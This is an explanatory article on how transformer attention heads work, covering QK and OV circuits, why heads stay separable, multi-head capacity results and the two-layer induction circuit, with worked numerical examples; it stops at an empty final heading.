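# Why attention heads take on specific functions, and how far the transformer's structure explains what it learns

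## What an attention head is and what training decides

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes sequences, most often text. Most large language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, small parallel units that move information from one position in the text to another. The designers fix how many heads there are and what arithmetic each one performs. The numbers inside a head start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. After training, many heads do a recognizable job. For example, one takes information from the previous word, and another detects an earlier copy of the current word. The designers didn't specify these jobs, but similar ones appear in many separately trained models. How much of this comes from the design, and how much from the data and the course of training?

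### From text to the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens for English and German). A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the smaller of the paper's two models. Attention alone does not use word order, so the original design adds a second vector to each embedding, built from sine and cosine waves, to encode the token's position.

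Each position now has one vector, which runs through the whole network. A layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Every block of the network contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, the stream after layer $\ell$ is the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added:

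$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from these scores.

The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors to control their size. For a fixed input, neighbouring matrices can absorb most of its effect, so the omission does little harm for tracing information through the network. It matters more for working out what a transformer can compute.

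### Inside an attention layer

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. An attention head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query determines what counts as a match for position $i$. The head compares the query with the keys and moves the values.

The head scores how much position $i$ should take from position $j$ by computing the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ and dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of both vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would make the gradients very small. A language model also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. For each position, a softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides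 each exponential by their sum. The resulting weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one for each position, form the attention pattern $A$.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream. In one line:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

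The four matrices appear only as two products. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what it moves. To show how separate the two are, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so the model is nonlinear only in how it chooses where to attend.

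An attention layer has several heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with queries, keys and values 64 numbers long, which cost about as much to compute as a single head of the full 512. Their reason for splitting was that one head has to average over whatever it attends to, and the averaging hinders a layer from picking up different kinds of information at different positions. In their description the layer lays the eight results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. That makes it look as if the heads get mixed together before anything reaches the residual stream. They do not. Write $r^h$ for the result of head $h$, and cut the large matrix into one block of columns per head:

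$$W_O \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^8 \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + \dots + W_O^8 r^8$$

This identity is exact and follows from ordinary matrix multiplication. With two heads of width one, the output matrix has two columns $a$ and $b$, and its product with $(r^1, r^2)$ is $r^1 a + r^2 b$. Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream, and no head uses what the other heads in its layer have computed. The identity lets researchers speak of a single head's output, even though the usual code never computes it separately.

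### Three tokens worked through

Suppose the text so far is "Anna's dogs often" and the model has to choose between "bark" and "barks". In this invented model, the four coordinates of the residual stream stand for noun, number (1 for plural, −1 for singular), adverb, and the number of the coming verb, which starts blank. The head has width one, so its queries, keys and values are single numbers and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ changes nothing. Its query is twice the adverb coordinate, which gives 2 at "often". Its key is the noun coordinate and its value is the number coordinate.

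| Token | Residual stream | Key | Score from "often" | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | (0, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | −1 |
| dogs | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.787 | 1 |
| often | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0 |

The weights are $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their sum, 9.39. The weighted sum of the values is $-0.107 + 0.787 = 0.68$. The output matrix writes this number into the fourth coordinate, so the stream at "often" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.68). Later layers can use the 0.68 to favour "bark".

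"Anna's" still contributes a little of the wrong number. If training doubled the query, the score for "dogs" would rise to 4, its weight to 0.965 and the output to 0.95. The QK circuit is a four-by-four table with a single non-zero entry, which links adverbs to nouns. The OV circuit also has a single non-zero entry, which links number to the number of the coming verb. Either circuit can change without the other. If the value were the noun coordinate instead, the head would attend to "dogs" as before but copy different information. Because the attention weights must sum to one, the head also writes at positions where its output isn't useful. At "Anna's", it can attend only to "Anna's" itself, so it writes −1.

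The coordinates of a real model have no labels, and a typical head is 64 or 128 dimensions wide, so working out what its matrices do takes research.

### MLP layers, and some vocabulary

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that widens it (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original size. Barez and colleagues describe the usual division of labour as one in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. This division is rough, and researchers understand attention better than MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on models without MLP layers and said they had had much less success in understanding those layers.

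A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input or of the coming output, as the fourth coordinate does in the example. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. (The QK and OV circuits carry the same name, although each is just a product of two matrices inside one head.)

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what the model can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset and so is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. The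 toy head would write −0.89 at the last position of "Anna's dog often". A researcher could substitute that number for the head's output at the same position in "Anna's dogs often" and check whether the model now prefers "barks".

### Slot, function and explanation

Someone who reports that a model "has a head for verb agreement" is making three claims at once, and they need different evidence.

Attention heads are part of the network's design. The designers choose how many there are, such as eight or ninety-six, and all of them exist before training.

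Training determines what a head does. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". To find out what a head has learned, researchers look at its trained matrices or at its attention patterns on real text. Vaswani and colleagues looked at attention patterns in 2017 and remarked that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". They based this on a set of suggestive pictures, which are evidence only about what the heads do.

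A picture of a head's attention pattern can suggest a function that seems sensible to a human reader but doesn't describe what the model relies on. Kadem and Zheng recount experiments by Jain and Wallace, who could change attention patterns drastically and still get the same predictions. Removing the head gives better evidence, but it can mislead too. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so each looks unnecessary, and the damage appears only when both are removed. Even a well-tested circuit usually explains only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation. The same head may also do other work on other text.

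### What architectural bias means

The architecture gives a transformer its attention heads, and it may also influence what they learn in training. Some bias toward particular solutions is unavoidable, because data alone never determine how a learner should treat cases it has not seen. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) restates the standard view in machine learning that a model cannot generalise without an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others. Architectural bias is the part of that preference that comes from the network's design. It covers what the design can represent, what it can represent easily, and what gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) finds in it.

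Limits on what transformers can represent rule out few functions. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, finds that transformers can still approximate very broad classes of functions with sparse attention or fewer heads, provided that information can travel across the whole input. The survey also notes that such guarantees often show only that a suitable transformer exists, not that training would find it. Results about representation are more informative when the model's size is fixed and the input keeps growing. One example is Majority, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. A softmax head can compute the share of ones by attending equally to every bit. Theories that let a head attend to only one position predict that Majority is hard for transformers, but in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and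 Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers learn it and generalise to inputs longer than any in training.

Attention designs differ much more in how wide a network they need. Altabaa and colleagues analyse a family of lookup tasks of size $m$, in which a query must be matched to its key. One softmax head solves the task with a width proportional to $m$. If the heads can only average evenly over the text, a network with $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers needs a width of order $2^m/(D(p+m))$. Going from $m = 10$ to $m = 20$ doubles the width needed with the softmax head and multiplies the width needed with even averaging by more than five hundred. They found the same gap when they trained both kinds of network.

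An architecture that can represent fewer things overall can still represent some of them more compactly. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. At fixed numerical precision, recurrent networks can recognise more languages (formally, sets of strings) than transformers can, but some languages that a compact transformer can describe require an exponentially larger recurrent network. The proof uses an idealised head that attends to exactly one position, so it is better evidence about matching and lookup than about averaging.

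Training does not find every function that a transformer can represent. The standard example is Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string is even. A transformer with layer normalisation can represent Parity but does not learn it in training. Altabaa and colleagues trained a network of four layers with four heads each on up to 65,536 examples, and it failed to fit even those. This suggests that the obstacle is the search for a solution, since a network that only generalised badly would still have fitted its training data.

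In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the difficulty of Parity to its sensitivity, since flipping any single bit changes the answer. They prove that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input like this sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights, where a small change ruins the solution. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show that the weights for such functions take up zero volume, so a random starting point almost surely misses them. Their theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it may not apply literally at practical sizes. It also rules out parity over a few fixed positions, which Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers learned easily in tests of up to 256 bits.

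The most informative result about attention heads in that set of experiments comes from a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and returning what followed it, which is what an induction head does. Under most of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, this task is easy, and so are versions that chain two or three such lookups. The small transformers learned the single lookup and could still do it on inputs up to eight times longer than those in training, but they did not reliably learn the chains.

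## The constraints that make a head a separable part

The division of an attention layer into heads reflects its computation, because each head has its own softmax, works with a limited number of dimensions, and adds its output to the residual stream independently. The layer's output is a sum with one term per head, but that alone doesn't make heads natural units, since any large matrix can be cut into blocks that may not correspond to anything in the computation. The three constraints push training in different directions, and only the softmax separates heads strictly.

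### One softmax per head

A head averages whatever it attends to, so it blends items that it fetches from different positions. Suppose a model reads "5 − 3 =" and a head at the equals sign has to collect both digits, which are stored in the same coordinate of the residual stream at their own positions. If the head attends equally to the two digits, it gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. It would also get 4 from "3 − 5" and from "7 − 1". The model could double this average to get the sum, but it couldn't recover the difference from it.

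Uneven weights help a little. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head gets 4.8, and if the digits run only from 0 to 8, every pair gives a different result. A later layer could then recover both digits in principle, but it would have to distinguish results 0.1 apart, and the attention weights would have to stay nearly constant across inputs.

Using two heads avoids the problem. If each head gives its own digit a score of 5 and the other digit a score of 0, and ignores the remaining tokens, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.993 and 0.007. The first head gets 4.99 and writes it into one free coordinate, and the second gets 3.01 and writes it into another. Both digits and their order are now available.

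A single head can still fetch two items if they are already stored in different coordinates. Suppose the first digit, 5, were stored in coordinate 1 at its position, and the second digit, 3, in coordinate 2 at its position. A head attending equally to both positions would output (2.5, 1.5), and doubling the OV matrix would restore (5, 3). The single softmax therefore pushes towards separate heads mainly where a model has to fetch the same kind of information from several places and keep track of which place it came from.

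### Narrow matrices and added outputs

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, each 64 dimensions wide. Each head's QK matrix is 768 by 768, with 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two thin matrices that together have only 98,304. Its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is therefore at most 64. The same is true of the OV matrix.

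A head's query thus depends on at most 64 directions of the stream, and changes in the remaining 704 do not affect it. Its keys and values have the same limit, and everything it adds to the stream lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. These four subspaces can all differ, as they do in the "Anna's dogs" example.

A single head can carry only part of the residual stream from one position to another, and training determines which part. Copying the whole stream would take all twelve heads of the layer, each attending to the same position and carrying a different twelfth of the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads this narrow can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap, in which case they don't interact. But the design doesn't reserve a subspace for each head. Without overlap, one layer's twelve heads, at 64 dimensions each, would fill the whole stream, which also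 has to hold the embedding and the outputs of the MLP layers and every other attention layer.

Heads in the same layer can't use each other's results, so a head whose attention pattern depends on another head's output has to sit in a later layer. The design therefore favours jobs that can run in parallel within a layer. Adding the heads' outputs together doesn't stop heads from sharing a job. Two heads can each write half of the same vector, or one can partly cancel what the other writes, and later layers receive only the total.

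### What can change inside a head without any effect

Different weights can produce exactly the same head. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $S$, apply $S^\top$ to the queries and apply the inverse of $S$ to the keys. The QK matrix stays the same:

$$(S^\top W_Q)^\top (S^{-1} W_K) = W_Q^\top S S^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The values and the output matrix allow the same kind of change, with any other invertible matrix $T$:

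$$(W_O T^{-1})(T W_V) = W_O W_V$$

Each of these matrices has 4,096 entries that can vary freely, so a head has 8,192 degrees of freedom that make no difference to the model. The order of the heads is also arbitrary because the layer adds their outputs, and twelve heads can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways.

The seventeenth number in a head's query therefore has no meaning of its own, since a change of $S$ can mix it with the other 63. The two products are the meaningful objects, which is one reason to describe a head by its QK and OV circuits.

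The same freedom can distort measurements. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, multiplying a head's query matrix by a constant and dividing its key matrix by the same constant. The attention scores don't change, but one matrix's gradient grows and the other's shrinks. A researcher who ranks heads by gradient size can therefore get different rankings for two models that compute the same function.

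Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom on the query-key side. Many current models use it instead of adding a position vector to the embedding. It splits the 64 coordinates of each query and key into 32 pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Only the distance between two tokens then affects the score, through a rotation $R_{j-i}$ that sits between the two matrices:

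$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

The rotation $R_{j-i}$ now sits between $S$ and its inverse, so they cancel only if $S R_{j-i} S^{-1} = R_{j-i}$ for every distance. For example, if the query and key are both (1, 1) in a single pair of coordinates, and $S$ doubles the query's first coordinate and halves the key's, the score without rotation is 2 before and after the change. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, the original key (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) and the score is 0. After the change, the key (0.5, 1) becomes (−1, 0.5), and its score with the new query (2, 1) is −1.5.

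The changes that survive can only rotate or rescale each pair separately, which leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 in total instead of 4,096. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that these are the only changes that survive on the query-key side, apart from special cases such as two heads with identical score functions. They add that having fewer redundant changes lets the same number of weights express more functions, and they offer this as a reason rotary encoding is popular. Their argument does not show that the additional functions are useful for language.

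Values and outputs keep their full freedom, because the rotation does not touch them. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for changes of coordinates that make a model easier to store at low precision, uses the freedom in the value-output space and leaves the query-key space alone because rotary encoding leaves too little to work with there. (Where several heads share keys and values, as in many recent designs, they also have to share $T$.)

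These redundancies matter when researchers compare two trained networks. Tran, Bui and their co-authors took small image and text transformers, with six layers and four heads per layer, and retrained only the first attention layer from different random starts. Averaging the weights of two copies without aligning them raised the loss. Putting the heads in matching order still left 62–91% of that increase, while also aligning the coordinates inside each matched pair of heads left 7–12%. Most of the apparent difference between the copies therefore lay in arbitrary coordinates. But when they retrained entire models on large datasets, the loss along the straight line between two models stayed high even after alignment.

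### Why heads do not mix

Inside a head, any invertible mixing of coordinates is harmless. The same is not true between heads, and the softmax is the reason. To see this, leave the softmax out, so that the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is just the score. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the scores that two heads give to position $j$, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ for their OV matrices. Then

$$s_1 W_1 + s_2 W_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_1 + s_2)(W_1 + W_2) + (s_1 - s_2)(W_1 - W_2)\right]$$

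The right-hand side describes two new heads, one using the sum of the original QK matrices and the other using their difference. Both carry a mixture of the original contents, and together they compute exactly what the original pair computed. The new matrices can have twice the rank, but if the heads are wide enough to hold them, both descriptions fit the function equally well, so the question of what the first head does would have no definite answer.

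The softmax breaks this identity because it is not linear in the scores. Suppose one head gives two positions the scores 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0. Their weights on the first position are 0.982 and 0.5, which average 0.741. A head that used the average scores, 2 and 0, would put a weight of 0.881 on that position.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) rules out every way of merging two heads other than averaging their scores. It proves that if the heads in a layer all have different QK matrices, their outputs can sum to zero on every input only if every OV matrix is zero. A head therefore cannot be a combination of heads with other QK matrices, because subtracting the combination from the head would give zero on every input with OV matrices that are not zero.

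A calculation from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, shows why this is true. Build an input from one special token followed by $m$ copies of an ordinary token, and look at the last position. Let $r$ be the exponential of the difference between a head's score for the special token and its score for a copy. The head's weight on the special token is then

$$\frac{r}{m + r}$$

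Every head follows a curve of this shape as $m$ grows, but heads with different values of $r$ follow different curves.

| Copies of the ordinary token | Weight with r = 1 | Weight with r = 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 8.3 |

If the second head were a multiple of the first, the ratio would stay constant. The same reasoning works for any number of heads, because curves of this form with different values of $r$ are linearly independent. For two heads with different QK matrices, almost any choice of the two tokens gives different values of $r$.

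Kim and Kim turn this into a method for recovering a layer's heads without seeing its weights. They assume a single attention layer, access to one number computed from its output at the last position, and the freedom to feed in any vectors. By varying the number of copies, they recover each head's QK matrix and the content it contributes to that number, up to the order of the heads. The method needs $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ inputs for $H$ heads and $d$ dimensions, or about 28 million for a layer the size of GPT-2's. That is impractical, and the method requires exact arithmetic, but it shows that the division into heads is a property of the function the layer computes and not just of the code.

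Tran and colleagues use this independence result in their 2024 paper to prove that the changes described above are the only ones that leave the output of a layer without rotary encoding unchanged. Their proof assumes that the heads are no wider than the residual stream, that the QK and OV matrices have the full rank that the width allows, and that no two heads share a QK matrix. Randomly initialised weights meet these conditions with probability one. The theorem covers only a single attention layer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the corresponding question for deep networks of softmax attention layers as an open problem.

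### When two heads share a pattern

The condition that no two heads share a QK matrix is necessary. If two heads have the same attention pattern $A$, their combined output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_1 x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} W_2 x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} (W_1 + W_2)\, x_j$$

When heads have the same QK matrix, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the layer's output. Kim and Kim therefore merge such heads before counting them, and discard a merged head if the sum is zero. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does the reverse, splitting one head into two with the same QK matrix and with OV matrices equal to $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ times the original. The layer's output is the same for every $\alpha$.

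Removing a head can therefore have different effects in models that compute the same function. Suppose two heads always attend to the previous token and act on a single coordinate, one multiplying it by 3 and the other by −2. Their outputs add, so together they multiply it by 1. Other models could do the same with factors of 1 and 0, or 100 and −99. Removing the first head takes away 3 times the coordinate in the first model, the whole output in the second, and 100 times the coordinate in the third. The experiment measures how training happened to divide the content between the heads, which cannot be inferred from the layer's behaviour.

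Exact sharing almost never happens by chance, so the practical question is how much a near match allows. Suppose the patterns are $A^1$ and $A^2$, and someone adds a matrix $Z$ to the first head's OV matrix and subtracts it from the second's. The combined output at position $i$ changes by

$$\sum_j (A^1_{ij} - A^2_{ij})\, Z\, x_j$$

If two heads put weights of 0.97 and 0.95 on the previous token, moving content from one head to the other changes what they take from that token by only 2% of the content moved. This can happen even when their QK matrices differ, as long as their patterns agree on the text that the model actually processes, which is a tiny part of the inputs that the independence theorem covers. Kim and Kim encounter the same difficulty when recovering heads from observed outputs. Small errors in the outputs can produce larger errors in the recovered heads. The factor by which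 they grow depends on the model, and no single bound on it holds if the heads are only required to differ.

The boundary between heads therefore constrains routing more than content. Two different attention patterns need two heads, however the weights are arranged. But where patterns coincide, training can place the content in either head or spread it over both, limited only by the rank of each OV matrix. This limit gives training a reason to spread content, since two heads of 64 dimensions that attend to the same place can together move 128 dimensions of information from it. Functions do seem to cross head boundaries in real models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that the functional parts of attention layers in a language model with 67 million parameters typically span several heads.

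### Several narrow heads or one wide one

One head of 768 dimensions has as many weights as twelve heads of 64, but it has only one attention pattern. Splitting it into twelve gives twelve patterns but puts a tight rank limit on each head, which the wide head doesn't have. The blending example gives one reason to split. Theorists have also worked out the drawbacks of splitting and found a benefit unrelated to fetching several items at once.

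In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that a head can produce any attention pattern on a given text if it is at least as wide as the text is long, provided that the token vectors are linearly independent and every attention weight in the pattern is positive. They also gave a counterexample for narrower heads. With a width of one and two tokens whose vectors are 1 and 0, the second token's query is always zero, so both of its scores are zero. It therefore attends equally to both tokens and cannot attend 75% to one and 25% to the other, whatever the head's learned weights.

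They also showed that layers whose heads keep a fixed, larger width, however many heads there are, can compute functions that layers with the usual narrow heads cannot. Their proof uses a layer of wide heads that all have the same QK matrix. By the derivation above, those heads are equivalent to one head with a single pattern and a full-rank OV matrix. Narrow heads cannot compute the same function because none has enough rank to reproduce that pattern.

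Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained versions of BERT-large, a text model of that period with 336 million parameters. Going from 8 to 32 heads without changing the total size made each head a quarter as wide, but it lowered scores only slightly, from 90.9 to 90.5 on a question-answering test and from 85.0% to 84.4% on a test of logical relations between sentences. With the head width fixed at 128, which was the text length for most of the training, adding heads raised the scores, but it also nearly doubled the number of parameters. Later models also don't follow the paper's recommendation to make heads as wide as the text is long. Language models now read many thousands of tokens with heads of 64 or 128 dimensions, so they can't need the ability to produce every possible attention pattern on every text.

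Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, considers a more modest task. His model has $m$ items, each with a $d$-dimensional vector, and a fixed list of relations between items, such as "item 7 should attend to item 41". Given any selection of the items, the layer has to find the related pairs among them. The limited resource is the total key width $D_K$, the number of heads times the width of each. In the central case, every item has exactly one target, so a layer gains nothing from attending to several items at once.

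A counting argument gives a minimum budget. The query and key matrices together hold $2dD_K$ numbers, and with a fixed number of bits in each, they can't distinguish more lists of relations than those bits allow. For $m'$ relations, $D_K$ must therefore be at least of order

$$\frac{m'}{d} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

This minimum is the same for one head as for many. The advantage of several heads comes from interference. When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors can't all be perpendicular, so a query meant for one item also responds slightly to the others. In Adler's construction, the true target's score grows in proportion to the head width $d_k$, and the noise in the scores is roughly

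$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

where $B$ is the number of targets that the head handles. Now divide a fixed budget among $h$ heads, so that each handles $m/h$ targets with a width of $D_K/h$. Substituting these values shows that the noise relative to the signal falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$. Four heads halve it. Narrower heads have a weaker signal, but each has so many fewer relations to keep apart that the exchange is worth making, until the heads become too narrow for other sources of noise.

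With $m/d$ heads, the construction needs a budget of order $(m/d)\log m$, which matches the minimum. With one head, it needs a budget larger by a factor of order $m/d$. Adler notes that this penalty applies to his own construction and that a cleverer design with one head might avoid it. Unlike real attention, the layer in the proof has items with random vectors, has no values, and takes the highest score that any head gives to a pair instead of applying a softmax.

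He gives a second version with a softmax in each head. Each head's weights must then sum to one, and the heads that don't handle a given item spread theirs almost evenly over the text. The construction works only if the text is long enough, relative to the number of heads, to dilute this background weight. The advantage of several heads shrinks to a factor of order $(m/d)/\log m$. For 6,144 items in 768 dimensions, that is 8 divided by 8.7, times an unknown constant, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether splitting helps at that size.

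Adler's experiments suggest that it does. He first trained the version without a softmax on up to 512 items in up to 64 dimensions, and found that the smallest sufficient budget closely followed $(m/d)\log m$. The best number of heads grew with $m/d$, and at that budget the heads were only 5 to 24 dimensions wide. He then trained a full transformer block on 6,144 token embeddings from GPT-2, which were kept fixed. The block had to recall a stored partner for the query token, find the pair in the text that contained the partner, and return the pair's other member. Each pair occupied a single position, so the block needed to attend to only one position.

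With a total key width of 512, blocks with enough heads were almost perfectly accurate. Single-head blocks did worse at every total width. From a width of 256 upwards, some of their training runs collapsed to near-zero accuracy, and the rest levelled off at about 81%. The collapsed runs suggest a training problem as well as a capacity problem, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. At the smallest total width, eight heads had only eight dimensions each and did worse than fewer, wider heads. When Adler used a simpler version of the task with more room, placing 64 items in 32 dimensions, a single head was competitive.

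## How two layers of heads form an induction circuit

Composition occurs when a head uses what a head in an earlier layer has written to the residual stream. Its best-understood result is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mira Lund" has appeared once in a text and "Mira" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lund". Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and found none in models with one layer.

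### The circuit on a repeated name

A model given the text "Mira Lund met Mira" has to predict what follows the second "Mira". In this example, each word is one token and, as in many models, a start marker comes before the text.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. Its QK circuit uses position to make each token attend to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies the identity of that earlier token into a part of the residual stream that the embedding does not use. The stream at "Lund" now encodes both "Lund" and the token before it, "Mira".

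The induction head sits in the second layer. At the last position, its query matrix reads the current token, "Mira". Its key matrix reads the notes about what came before each token, not the tokens themselves. The QK circuit gives a high score wherever a note matches the query. In the table, a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0.

| Token | Note from the previous-token head | Score from the last "Mira" | Weight |
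|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| Mira | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| Lund | Mira | 6 | 0.990 |
| met | Lund | 0 | 0.002 |
| Mira | met | 0 | 0.002 |

The induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token, "Lund". Its value matrix reads the token's identity from the vector at that position, and its output matrix writes this in a direction that the model's last matrix turns into a higher score for "Lund". The key matrix reads a different part of the same vector.

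A score of 6 is enough only for a short text. With a thousand non-matching tokens, the weight on "Lund" would drop to 0.29, and the head would need a score of about 11.5 to restore it to 0.99. The score needed grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so longer texts are not a serious obstacle.

The circuit does not depend on which particular tokens it processes. To check this, Elhage and colleagues gave their model an input in which the same sequence of random tokens appeared three times, so knowing which words usually follow others could not help. The induction heads still found the right positions. When the current token hasn't occurred before, these heads attend to the start marker and contribute almost nothing.

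### The circuit in matrices

Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$ and $P$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving out position information and all other heads, the stream after the first layer is $x_j = e_j + P e_{j-1}$. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the induction head, and without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ has four terms:

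$$x_i^\top W x_j = e_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W P\, e_{j-1} + e_{i-1}^\top P^\top W e_j + e_{i-1}^\top P^\top W P\, e_{j-1}$$

The term $e_i^\top W e_j$ compares the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ directly, which is all a first-layer head can do. Induction needs the term $e_i^\top W P\, e_{j-1}$ to dominate, because that term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. $WP$ therefore has to match each token with itself. $P$ moves a token's identity into a new subspace, and $W$ connects that subspace back to the original one.

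Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the earlier head's output enters through the key. In Q-composition it enters through the query, and in V-composition through the value. With V-composition, the two heads behave like one additional head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers would together move information two positions. Q- and K-composition are more powerful because they change where a head attends, and no single ordinary head can reproduce the result.

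*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* analyzes a two-layer model in which the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. The paper measures composition by the size of the product of the two heads' matrices relative to the sizes of the individual matrices. A software bug distorted the published diagram of this measure, and a corrected diagram was later added.

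A second check is the sign of the eigenvalues. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves, or copies them, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that it contains groups of tokens that raise one another's scores. Strong composition doesn't guarantee this, since the product could also be large and negative. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching term and the OV circuit. The test isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens.

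In a comment on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account by replacing the learned attention scores with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore fits the previous-token head almost perfectly, but even with the added matches it leaves about a quarter of the effect of the induction head's attention unexplained.

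A previous-token head can affect the model's output solely through the induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies small two-layer transformers that learned an artificial matching task with 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's attention patterns and values intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The same cut hurt performance more earlier in training, so the first-layer heads had contributed directly to predictions before the model came to rely on the circuit.

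GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing induction. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position to the current token. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues report evidence for this mechanism and point out that it works only if the residual stream contains position information. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, but their own models didn't, and models with rotary encoding don't either, so those models can't use this mechanism.

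### What one layer can do

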